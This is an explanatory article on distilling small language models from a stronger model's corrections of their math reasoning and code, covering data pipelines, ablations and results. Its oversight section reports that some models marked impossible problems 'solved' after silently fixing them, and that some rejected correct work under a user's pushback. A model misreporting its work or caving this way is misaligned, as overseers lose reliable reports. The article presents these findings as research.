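# Training a weaker model on a stronger model's corrections of its reasoning and code

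## What the pipeline does and the terms it uses

Training on corrections is a way to improve a small language model with the help of a larger one. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. The smaller model attempts a problem and writes out its working, the larger model looks for mistakes and corrects them, and developers train the smaller model on the corrections. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. Good small models are useful because they can run on local machines, which helps with privacy and security, and because they cost less to run, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

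The weaker model is the student, and its first answer, including its working, is the draft. The stronger model is the corrector. It writes the correction, which usually contains the location of the error, the reason for it, and a repaired solution. The checker, which need not be a model, decides whether an answer is right. For an arithmetic problem, comparing the answer with the known one is enough. For a program, the checker can be a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Where there is no known answer or set of tests, developers fall back on a judge model, which can be wrong.

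### One record from start to finish

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method that used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the corrector. The instructions to GPT-4 included four annotated examples of what a correction should look like. In one, a man named James makes a film for $2,000. Each DVD costs $6 to produce and sells for 2.5 times that, and he sells 500 a day, five days a week. The question is how much profit he makes in 20 weeks.

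The draft has five steps. The first three find that James sells 500 × 5 × 20 = 50,000 DVDs at $15 each, with a profit of $9 on each. Step 4 multiplies $9 by 50,000 to get $450,000, and step 5 gives that as the answer. Every multiplication is right, but the draft leaves out the $2,000 James spent on making the film. The correction identifies step 4 as the incorrect step, explains the omission, and continues the solution from there to get $9 × 50,000 − $2,000 = $448,000.

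An and colleagues used the checker twice. They kept a draft only if its final answer differed from the known one, since they wanted mistakes, and they kept a correction only if its final answer matched. Both checks compare only the final number, so a correction that gave an invented reason for blaming step 2 but still arrived at $448,000 would pass.

From this one record a developer can build three kinds of training example.

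| The student receives | The student learns to write | In the DVD record |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The repaired solution | The full working, ending in $448,000 |
| The question and the draft | The correction | Step 4 omits the $2,000; the answer is $448,000 |
| The question and the draft | A verdict | The answer of $450,000 is incorrect |

When the student trains on only the question and the repaired solution, the training example leaves out the mistake. It is much like an example in which the corrector solved the problem from scratch.

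Pairing the question and draft with the correction keeps the mistake in view. An and colleagues used this format alongside ordinary worked solutions, and one detail of it matters a good deal. The input tells the student outright that the original solution is incorrect, then asks for the faulty step, the explanation and the repair. The student therefore practises finding and mending a fault that it already knows to be there. It never has to decide whether there is one. (Nor does it practise making the mistake, because training adjusts the student only on the output it should write, and the faulty draft belongs to the input.)

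The clearest example for verdicts is *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to judge its own answers. It stores each attempt as a question, an answer and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and puts equal numbers of right and wrong answers into every training batch. Without that balance, a student could get most of the reward by always giving the same verdict. The DVD record would supply one example of each kind, since the repaired solution can serve as a correct answer.

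The method still looks much the same as it did in 2023. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) sample several answers from the student, have a stronger model diagnose and correct one wrong answer, and discard corrections that don't reach the known result. In 90% of the training examples, the student receives the question and the wrong draft, and learns to write a short diagnosis followed by a corrected solution that keeps the sound opening steps. In the other 10%, it receives only the question and learns to write the corrected solution. The examples include no verdicts and leave out every problem the student always gets right. As in the 2023 correction data, every draft the student sees is wrong, so it gets no practice at checking a correct draft and leaving it unchanged.

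### The training terms

A draft's written reasoning is called its chain of thought. Models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write out the steps, and the corrector needs those steps to locate an error. If the draft had given only the figure $450,000, the corrector could only have called it wrong and solved the problem from scratch.

Developers usually train on such examples with supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies an input and a target text, and the training procedure adjusts the student's internal numbers to make each token of the target more probable, given the tokens before it. The adjustment is larger for tokens to which the student assigned a lower probability. The procedure does not test whether the target is true. If the corrector's explanation is nonsense, the student learns to write similar nonsense, which is why the quality of the checker matters so much.

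Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another. Song and Zheng (2026) describe both forms in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. When the student is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities, it learns how that model ranks the possible tokens at each point. Training on finished text, such as GPT-4's written corrections, gives the student only the tokens the stronger model wrote, but the developer doesn't need access to that model's probabilities.

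On-policy data is training data built on answers sampled from the current version of the student. Song and Zheng apply this strictly, so they count answers from the corrector as off-policy, and also answers from earlier versions of the student, because its mistakes change as it learns. Having the stronger model mark old answers again doesn't make them on-policy. By this standard, the drafts of An and colleagues were largely off-policy from the start, since they came from a mixture of models that included the corrector, GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues sample from the model they are about to train, so their drafts start on-policy and become increasingly off-policy during training.

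Thinking Machines uses chess to explain why this matters. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions that novices rarely reach. Playing alone keeps the novice in familiar positions, but the only feedback is the result of each game. The aim is to have a coach grade the novice's own moves. Corrections partly achieve this, because the corrector starts from the student's position, but it then plays the remaining moves itself, and the student may not be able to follow them.

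Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model gets right with a single attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The difference can be large. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 60 competition problems and found a pass@1 of 71.67% and a pass@16 of 86.67%. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out a correct one from the sixteen attempts. A model that could do this itself would give correct final answers to much of the share of problems counted in its pass@16, so the ability to judge answers is useful even to a developer who cares only about solving problems.

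### Three things the student might gain

A student trained on the DVD record might subtract the $2,000 the next time it is given such a problem, which would raise its first-answer accuracy, the share of problems it gets right without revising. It might instead get better at repair, such as correcting the $450,000 in the draft to $448,000. Or it might get better at error detection, such as identifying $450,000 as wrong, whether or not it can produce the right figure.

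Repair needs two numbers. The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong. If a is first-answer accuracy, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate, then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

If a student gets 60% of problems right at first, then corrects 30% of its wrong drafts and spoils 10% of its right ones, its final accuracy is 54% + 12% = 66%. A student that gets 66% right at first and never changes an answer has the same final accuracy, so a single score taken after revision cannot show which ability has improved.

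These abilities appear to be separate in practice. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and measures each separately. A Claude model detected 10% of errors, against 82% for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected their own answers at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Presumably a model can correct an error it has not noticed by working the problem again and reaching a different answer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems, though the distinction between the abilities still applies.

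The same separation appears after training. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflective passages in the training data mainly raised first-answer accuracy. In the pilot experiments of *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), students learned to predict verified corrections but did not reliably get better at recovering from errors. How to interpret a study's results therefore depends on what it tested. An and colleagues trained their students on corrections but had them write none during evaluation. They scored one answer per question, so the improvements they report are in first answers.

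### The name

This arrangement has no settled name. "Weak-to-strong reflection" would describe the draft's path from the weak model to the strong one, but the strong model teaches the weak one, and "weak-to-strong" already has an established meaning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on labels from weak ones, as an analogy for people supervising future systems more capable than themselves. When a GPT-2-level model labeled the data for language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection* uses nearly the same words for an unrelated technique in image-generating diffusion models.

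Most researchers use other terms. An and colleagues use "learning from mistakes". Chen, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Personalised Distillation*, introduced the term "personalised distillation" for code generation, where the student tries a task first and the stronger model refines the attempt. "Correction distillation" is also in use, and Zhu and colleagues group such work under "error aware data construction". *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses "student-conditioned trace construction" for a variant that edits the student's own drafts and uses the chosen versions as training targets.

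The roles can also be reversed. In June 2026, Jin and colleagues had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answers. They kept the comments that led to correct revisions and passed a usefulness check, then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had seen such comments. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction and does not have to solve the problem or judge the answer. On a test of instruction-following, the stronger model's average score rose from 61.60% to 68.74%.

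### Why the difference matters for oversight

Oversight here means reliably checking what AI systems produce. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could review properly. Models that help with the review must reject bad work, even when it looks competent. A student trained only to imitate good answers has not been directly trained to do this. Thinking Machines cites an earlier finding that students can learn a stronger model's style and confidence without its accuracy, which would probably make them poor reviewers.

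The self-verification experiments of Chen and colleagues test fairly directly whether a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at judging solutions. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, and then had them judge solutions written by another model. Training to solve problems changed the smallest model's judging accuracy from 45.58% to 45.95%, lowered the middle one's from 59.82% to 55.19%, and raised the largest one's from 64.46% to 68.84%. Training to judge raised all three, to 62.31%, 65.69% and 69.50%. So learning to solve problems better does not reliably make a model a better judge, although it helped the largest model nearly as much as training to judge did. The experiments did not include a corrector, so they apply to correction data only by analogy.

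Much stronger models show a similar gap. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models a set of valid mechanics problems and 30 others that a changed value or assumption had made physically impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 valid problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer, 16 of 25, but rejected 28. Three more recent models together failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still reported the original as "solved". A program that reads only the reported status would miss these flaws. The faults were in the questions rather than in somebody's answer, but the models still repaired a fault without rejecting the problem that contained it, and training on corrections alone might encourage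 this.

Current models can spot simple errors in worked solutions. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) inserted mistakes such as a reversed sign into solutions of introductory structural problems. All 13 models tested caught at least 90.4% of the mistakes, including one that could solve only 64.5% of the problems itself. The models differed far more when a simulated learner insisted that correct work was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, they rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of the correct solutions, depending on the model. Training data made up entirely of wrong drafts gives a student no practice in defending correct work, which a useful reviewer also has to do.

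## Correcting written reasoning

The DVD-sales record comes from a method that An and colleagues named LEMA, for "learning from mistakes". They applied it mainly to two collections of math problems with known answers. GSM8K has 7,473 grade-school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH, which is much harder, has 7,500 competition problems for training and 5,000 for testing.

### From a wrong draft to a training pair

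For each training question, An and colleagues sampled several draft solutions from a mix of Llama-2, WizardLM, WizardMath, Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The correction prompt ended with "Incorrect Step:", so GPT-4 had to identify an incorrect step before it explained the error and corrected the solution from there.

After the two checks on final answers, 12,523 pairs of draft and correction remained for GSM8K and 6,306 for MATH. Models make many more mistakes on MATH, but its set is smaller, at least partly because GPT-4 often could not correct them.

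Later researchers have kept the format of locating, explaining and repairing errors but changed the details. An and colleagues left the correct opening steps out of the text that the student learns to write, because they supposed that copying those steps would teach it little. Zhu and colleagues restored the steps word for word. They also varied the corrector's instructions according to how the student failed, using the error rate and consistency of its sampled answers to each problem. The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, and the consistency is the share of those wrong answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose a student tries the DVD problem ten times and gets eight wrong answers, seven of which are $450,000. Its error rate is 0.8 and its consistency is 7/8, or about 0.88.

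| Type of failure | Error rate | Consistency | What the prompt requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.6 or more | 0.8 or more | Several different attacks on the mistaken idea |
| Inconsistent | 0.6 or more | Under 0.8 | A complete, structured way to solve the problem |
| Sporadic | Above 0, under 0.6 | Any | The smallest possible fix at the point of error |

The student in the DVD example is stubborn, so the corrector should target the idea that the cost of the film doesn't count. The scheme's reasoning is plausible, since a student that makes the same mistake seven times probably has a wrong method, while scattered answers suggest that it has no method. Zhu and colleagues report that their pipeline had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on two student models, but that result reflects the whole pipeline, not just the prompts.

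### How good the corrections are

Before generating data in bulk, An and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4's corrections to draft GSM8K solutions by Meta's Llama-2-70B. They rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. The excellent corrections identified the faulty step, explained the error sensibly and continued smoothly from the steps before it. The good ones had minor problems with continuity. The poor ones identified the wrong step as faulty or gave an unreasonable explanation.

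A final-answer check can let through a correction that misidentifies the error. One of the poor corrections was for a problem in which Tom, Tim and Paul have 152 photos between them, Tim has 100 fewer than the total, and Paul has 10 more than Tim. The draft correctly calculates 152 − 100 = 52 but gives this as Tom's number when it is Tim's. GPT-4 blamed the subtraction instead, gave an explanation that makes no sense, and still reached the right answer for Tom, 38.

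If 8% of all 12,523 GSM8K corrections were this bad, that would be about 1,000 corrections. But the sample had only 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The audit also covered only GSM8K, whose problems are easier than those in MATH. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K at the time but 42.5% on MATH, so its explanations of MATH mistakes may well have been worse.

Corrections probably contain more faults when there is no known answer to check them against. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o comment on 50,000 answers from educational websites, some right and some wrong, and trained students on the comments without such a check. They read 50 of the comments and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, such as faulting a correct step or missing an error. The two audits used different standards, so the difference between 8% and 20% can't be attributed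 to the check alone.

### What the student gained

An and colleagues compared training the student on worked solutions alone, most of them written by GPT-4, with training it on the same solutions plus the corrections. The baseline was therefore already ordinary distillation from the same strong model.

| Student | GSM8K, solutions only | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, solutions only | MATH, with corrections |
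|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 81.4% | 83.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2% | 77.9% | 19.7% | 20.8% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8% | 71.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.9% | 65.7% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.6% | 54.1% | 8.7% | 9.4% |

They also tested the five student models on two more sets of word problems and one of commonsense questions. Training on corrections raised first-answer accuracy in all 25 comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. Each gain is modest. For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, 2.1 points means about 28 more problems solved out of 1,319.

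The scores in both columns are somewhat inflated, and not necessarily by the same amount, because An and colleagues saved a copy of the student after every 100 of its 2,000 training steps, tried all 20 copies on the test questions and reported the best score. They also give the average of the three best copies, which for Llama-2-70B on GSM8K is 81.3% without corrections and 83.4% with them. So the gap does not depend on a single high-scoring copy, although they also used test scores to choose these three.

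A more serious worry is that the students with corrections did better only because they saw more data, about 45,000 examples against 32,000 on GSM8K. To test this, An and colleagues turned each correction into an ordinary worked solution by removing the draft and the explanation, leaving only the repaired reasoning. Both groups then had the same number of examples, covering the same questions. Of the five students, all but Llama-2-7B still did better with the corrections.

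Corrections are also longer than plain solutions, so An and colleagues added more GPT-4 solutions to the plain-solution set until both sets had 5.8 million tokens. Llama-2-70B then scored 82.1% with plain solutions and 83.5% with corrections, while Llama-2-13B scored 64.2% and 65.7%. By this measure, about a third of Llama-2-70B's original 2.1-point gain came from extra data, and the other 1.4 points came from something specific to corrections. Adding another million tokens of plain solutions raised its plain-solution score only from 82.1% to 82.2%.

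An and colleagues think the 7B exception suggests that stronger students learn more from mistakes. They may be right, but the evidence is one small model, and that model did gain from corrections in the main comparison.

They also looked for a mechanism by measuring perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. The gap in perplexity between wrong and right solutions was wider after training with corrections than after training on solutions alone, which should make the student less likely to write wrong ones. But the test used the correction data itself, and the students had already trained on the repaired solutions in it, so familiarity may account for part of the difference.

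### Which part of a correction matters

To test which parts of a correction help, An and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained Llama-2-70B. The model's score fell considerably when they removed the explanation or the repaired solution, but changed much less when they removed the label naming the faulty step. They suggest that the other two components already show which step is wrong.

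Explanations help less in newer results. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), each training example contains some correct steps, a wrong step and two possible continuations. The student learns to prefer the continuation that flags the error and gives the correct step over the one that builds on the error. A second version adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error after the flag. Across seven students, adding the explanation changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

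*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the drafts and target solutions stayed fixed and only the critique varied. One group of students saw accurate critiques, another saw critiques of unrelated problems, and a third saw a stock statement that the answer was incorrect. Their GSM8K scores were 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. But the model scored 85.3% before this training, so there was almost no room for a good critique to help.

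The explanation seems to matter more when the student has to write the repair itself. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the student sees a critique and the known answer, rewrites its draft from a chosen point, and learns from a stronger model's scoring of the rewrite. When the student saw the answer but no critique, it ended up worse than with standard on-policy distillation, probably because it jumped to the given answer without fixing the derivation, and so learned to state answers. In the seven-student experiment, the training text already contained the right step. That difference doesn't explain why Llama-2-70B, which was also given the repaired solution, did so much worse without explanations. It was a weaker model than most of those seven students and may have needed more help.

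Critiques are also good at locating errors. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) measures where a teacher model's token probabilities shift when it reads a student's draft alongside either a reference solution or a critique. With the reference solution, they shifted at both faulty and sound sentences, but with a critique they shifted only at the faulty ones. The effect was weaker when the student had written the critique.

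*Find, Fix, Reason* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) relies almost entirely on locating the problem. The student models answer questions about videos, and the corrector may not reveal the answer. For example, it tells a student to count the people between frames 13 and 17 again, rather than reporting that frame 15 shows three people. The student then trains on its own new answer, so it never has to imitate reasoning that is beyond it, as a LEMA student might.

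### Growing new questions

GSM8K and MATH have only about 7,500 training questions each, which limits how many different mistakes they can yield. An and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write new questions modeled on existing ones. They picked the existing questions only from those already in their correction data, whereas the usual approach picks them at random.

This restriction selects mostly questions of middling difficulty, because a question enters the correction data only when some model failed on it and GPT-4 then produced a correction with the right answer. Questions that are too easy produce no mistakes to correct, and GPT-4 cannot repair the mistakes on questions that are too hard. For example, the number of wrong drafts on MATH problems rises steadily from level 1 to level 5, while the number of successful corrections rises at first and then falls.

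With 10,000 starting questions for each approach, the restricted choice gave better MATH scores than the random one. Llama-2-70B rose from 25.0% with the original corrections to 29.3% with the expanded set, a much larger gain than the corrections had first brought. (Much of this depended on updating all of the student's parameters, which the discussion of training takes up.)

The new questions had no known answers, so An and colleagues sampled three answers from GPT-4 and took the majority, dropping the question if all three differed. This weakens the check because if GPT-4 makes the same mistake twice, its wrong answer becomes the reference answer. The program then accepts corrections that repeat the mistake and rejects those that avoid it. GPT-4 failed more than half of MATH, so this probably happened fairly often, but the students still improved.

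### How strong the corrector has to be

How often GPT-4 could correct a wrong draft depended heavily on which model had written it. On MATH, it corrected 37.5% of the wrong drafts by Llama-2-70B, 26.9% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 8.0% of its own (217 out of 2,696).

The three rates come from different sets of questions, as An and colleagues point out, and difficulty alone would put them in this order. Llama-2-70B fails on most of MATH, including many problems that GPT-4 finds easy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failures are a harder set, and the problems GPT-4 fails are by definition hard for it. The rates therefore don't establish that a model cannot find its own errors and needs a stronger one to correct it. The 37.5% rate is also close to the share of MATH problems that GPT-4 could solve from scratch, which suggests that it may often have solved the problem afresh, with little help from the draft.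 A fair comparison would have GPT-4 correct different models' drafts for the same questions.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) avoids this problem by placing an identical error either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Many models corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own output, often because they never started checking. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 56.7% of the errors in its own output, and 90.2% when the word "Wait" followed the error. Reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought and catch errors along the way, show much less of a gap between correcting users' errors and correcting their own. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 90.8% of its own errors without the added "Wait". GPT-4's poor result in 2023 is therefore a weak guide to current models. A failure to start checking cannot explain much of that result, because the LEMA prompt forced GPT-4 to name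 a faulty step. The difficulty of the questions is a more likely cause.

An and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5-Turbo as the corrector. They read 20 of its corrections, judged nearly half to be poor, and went back to GPT-4 despite the higher cost. They didn't train a student on GPT-3.5-Turbo's corrections, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the student would have performed.

Wang, Yue and Chen compared two correctors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on comments from each. The model averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests with comments by GPT-4o, and 52.0% with comments by the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Even GPT-4o-mini's comments worked better than GPT-4o's own worked solutions, which gave 50.4%. The comments were not filtered by a final-answer check, so any extra mistakes GPT-4o-mini made went into the training data. A check might have narrowed the gap between the two correctors.

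*ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small model can improve without a stronger model to correct it. The small model answers a question, and a program compares its answer with the known correct one. If the answer is wrong, the same model writes a reflection on where and why it went wrong and how to avoid the mistake, then tries again. Reflections that lead to a correct second answer become training data. Only about 14% of reflections did so, and 11% of those in mathematics. Mistral-7B's reflections on the MATH benchmark were so poor that Li and colleagues discarded them all.

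They then trained Llama-3-8B either on its own reflections or on GPT-4o's, and tested it on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Its first answers were right 30.2% of the time. The table gives its accuracy after one round of revision.

| Training method | Own reflections | GPT-4o's reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the reflection and second answer together | 43.8% | 52.0% |
| Learn the reflection, then the second answer | 49.4% | 41.2% |
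| Prefer reflections that led to right answers | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| Prefer reflections that GPT-4o rated higher | 39.2% | 48.0% |

GPT-4o's reflections did better with three of the four methods, but the best scores in the two columns differ by only 2.6 points, or 13 questions out of 500. That looks encouraging for small models. (The last method isn't fully independent of a stronger model, since GPT-4o picks the better reflections.)

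However, the student revised only the answers that the program had marked wrong, during testing as well as training. It could not spoil a right answer, and each request to revise was a hint that its first choice was wrong. LogiQA questions have four options, so switching at random to one of the other three would correct a third of the mistakes and raise accuracy to about 53.5%, higher than any figure in the table. Li and colleagues also tested the methods with the untrained model judging the first answers in place of the program. The second method, which uses the student's own reflections, still gave 50.2%, so its gain doesn't seem to depend on the hint. The first method fell from 43.8% to 32.8%.

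MATH is a better test because guessing helps little on it. Learning from its own reflections with the first method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 14.4% on first answers to 23.6% after revision. With the other three methods it reached only 14.5% to 15.2%, less than the 16.0% it reached by reflecting without any training.

A model of the same strength as the student might also replace a stronger corrector if it is shown the solution. The pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* used such corrections for 25%, 50% or 100% of the training updates, on two students and about a hundred questions each. At every level, the students did worse at continuing from a faulty opening than students trained without corrections.

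*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent direct comparison, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on either its own critiques or those of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, keeping only critiques that reached the known answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, first-answer accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.2% in both cases. When the students corrected another model's drafts, 7 of which were right, the one trained on its own critiques raised the number of correct answers to 10, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's raised it to 12. A difference of two problems is too small to establish that DeepSeek-R1's critiques train a better corrector, but the results fit the idea that a known answer can make up for some weakness in the model writing the critiques, at least for first-answer accuracy.

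They also trained the same student on the GPT-4o comments from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, which had greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B a year earlier. The student's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They blame the comments' brief style, because the student had learned to reason at length. GPT-4o was also no longer clearly the stronger model on such problems. It had scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, far below the student.

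## Correcting code with test results

Code has an advantage over written reasoning because a computer can run it. In mathematics, the only sign of an error in a draft is usually a wrong final answer. A failed test shows the corrector which input broke the program and what the program did with it, and the corrector can rerun the test to check the repair.

In their work on personalised distillation, Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT as the corrector and three code models as students: CodeGen-mono with 6 billion parameters (6B), CodeGen-mono with 16 billion (16B), and StarCoder with 15 billion.

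### From a failed program to a training example

The method needs programming tasks with tests. ChatGPT wrote 20,000 short Python tasks with a solution to each, then suggested five test inputs per task. Chen and colleagues ran ChatGPT's solutions on those inputs and recorded the outputs as the expected results, which left about 10,000 usable tasks. A program therefore counts as correct if it agrees with ChatGPT's program on the five inputs, even if ChatGPT's program has a bug.

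The algorithm then goes through the tasks one at a time. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list.

1. The student writes one program. Say it sorts the list and returns the second item from the end.
2. The computer runs the program on the five tests. If it passes them all, the algorithm skips the task. Here the list [3, 5, 5] gives 5 when the answer is 3, so the program fails.
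3. ChatGPT receives the task, its own earlier solution, the student's program and the error message, and writes a repair.
4. The computer runs the repair on the same five tests. If any test fails, the algorithm discards the repair.
5. If the repair passes, the algorithm stores two training examples. One pairs the task, the failed program and the error message with the repair. The other pairs the task alone with ChatGPT's original solution.

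Finally, the student trains on both sets together, which Chen and colleagues call the combined version. They also trained students on the repairs alone, either with the failed program in the input or with only the task.

The prompt in step 3 asks for the correct version closest to the student's code, but allows a complete rewrite if the code is "significantly wrong". In the example, the closest repair removes duplicates before sorting. ChatGPT's own solution might be quite different, for example, a loop that tracks the two largest values.

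| Student | Failed tasks | Valid repairs | Share repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-mono 6B | 6,500 | 3,250 | 50% | $5.50 |
| CodeGen-mono 16B | 6,200 | 2,800 | 45% | $6.50 |
| StarCoder | 4,300 | 2,500 | 58% | $4.30 |

ChatGPT's repairs of StarCoder's code cost less than a fifth of a cent each. The share repaired is low, though, considering that ChatGPT was given a passing solution every time and could have copied it. Presumably it often stayed close to the student's code and kept part of the bug.

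On one set of MBPP problems (short Python exercises), ChatGPT's repairs cost $0.65, while an earlier method that used human feedback cost more than $4,000. The student trained with ChatGPT's repairs had a higher pass@1 (47.8% against 36%) but a slightly lower pass@10 (64.8% against 68%).

### Failed tasks or repaired code

Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student sees only tasks it failed and learns from repairs of its own code. Either difference could explain an improvement. To separate them, Chen and colleagues trained one group of students on ChatGPT's own solutions to all 10,000 tasks, a second on its solutions to only the failed tasks, and a third on the repairs for those failed tasks. All three groups received only the task as input, so the table shows first-answer accuracy. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems.

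| Student and test | ChatGPT's solutions, all tasks | ChatGPT's solutions, failed tasks | Repairs, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, HumanEval | 32.4% | 31.7% | 34.6% |
| 6B, MBPP | 43.1% | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| 16B, HumanEval | 34.0% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| 16B, MBPP | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.7% |

Training on repairs gave better results than training on ChatGPT's solutions to the same tasks in every row, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. Restricting the training to failed tasks had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.7. The repairs therefore seem to matter more than the restriction to failed tasks. One row alone would not be enough to show this, since 3 points on HumanEval is only about five problems.

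The comparison is somewhat unfair to task selection, however, because the failed tasks supplied only about a third as many examples. The roughly equal results may mean that each example from a failed task is more useful, or that the extra 7,000 standard examples added little. Training on a random third of the standard examples would have distinguished these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

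Repairs help more at pass@10 in three of the four rows. On HumanEval, the 6B student scored 50.7% when trained on ChatGPT's solutions to the failed tasks and 55.3% when trained on repairs, while the 16B student scored 53.9% and 63.9%. One plausible reason is that repairs preserve the variety in the student's approaches, while ChatGPT's solutions make the student's code more like ChatGPT's. Adding the 10,000 standard examples to the 6B student's repair data lowered its pass@10 on HumanEval from 56.1% to 48.7%, which fits this explanation.

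Training on repairs did worse than training on the full standard set only in the last row, where the standard set's similarity to the test gave it some advantage. ChatGPT had modeled the standard set's tasks on MBPP problems, and about 18% of the MBPP test problems had a close match in that set, compared with 7.5% in the 16B student's repair data. When Chen and colleagues removed 55 such problems from the test, the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.2.

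### Whose mistakes, and how many rounds

If repairs help because they fit the student, repairs made for one model should help another less. Chen and colleagues trained the 16B student on the combined data made for the 6B student. It scored 33.0% on HumanEval and 43.2% on MBPP, compared with 36.4% and 51.4% when trained on its own data, even though the 6B student's dataset was larger.

This looks like good evidence for on-policy data, but the experiment changed both the tasks and the repairs. The 6B student's failures include tasks that the 16B student could already do, so the borrowed data was a worse match partly because of its tasks. Separating the two effects hardly matters in practice, because a new set of repairs costs a few dollars.

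A student's mistakes also change as it learns, which is a reason to collect corrections and train on them again. After one round, the 6B student failed 4,000 tasks, down from 6,500. ChatGPT repaired 35% of these, compared with 50% of the earlier failures, probably because the easier failures had gone. Training on the 1,400 new repairs lowered first-answer accuracy from 33.8% to 32.7% on HumanEval but raised it from 42.8% to 45.1% on MBPP. Accuracy after a revision rose by 1.2 points on HumanEval and 0.7 points on MBPP.

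### Revising at test time

To measure accuracy after revision, Chen and colleagues ran each of the student's programs on visible tests, and the student revised only the programs that failed. On HumanEval, the visible tests are the examples in the problem description, about two per problem, and separate hidden tests determine the score. On MBPP, the visible tests also determine the score, which makes revision easier.

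For the 6B student with combined data, one revision raised accuracy from 33.8% to 35.5% on HumanEval and from 42.8% to 48.9% on MBPP. If the revisions broke no correct drafts, they fixed fewer than 3% of the wrong ones on HumanEval. Some wrong drafts passed the visible tests, so the student did not revise them.

Chen and colleagues then removed the error messages from both training and testing. Scores for first answers changed little on HumanEval and rose by 2 points on MBPP. The gain from revising shrank from 1.7 points to 1.3 on HumanEval, and from about 6 points to about 3 on MBPP. The error message helps, but at least half the gain remained without it. The student still had the information that its program had failed, since it was asked to revise only failed programs.

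The target matters more than the message. In one control, the student saw its failed program and the error but was trained to write ChatGPT's own solution instead of a repair. In the earlier example, the student would see its sorting program and learn to answer with the unrelated loop. With this training, revision lowered the 6B student's pass@10 on HumanEval from 51.3% to 47.9%. With real repairs as targets, revision raised it slightly, from 56.1% to 56.9%.

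The fall is odd because the procedure should revise only wrong programs, which cannot lower pass@10. Some correct programs probably failed a visible test and were revised by mistake. Chen and colleagues used simple rules to extract those tests from badly formatted descriptions, which may have garbled a few. On MBPP, where a correct program passes every visible test by definition, the same control improved from 67.6% to 71.4%. A student trained to replace its code with an unrelated solution seems to fix some wrong programs but break correct ones when given them to revise.

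### Adding explanations

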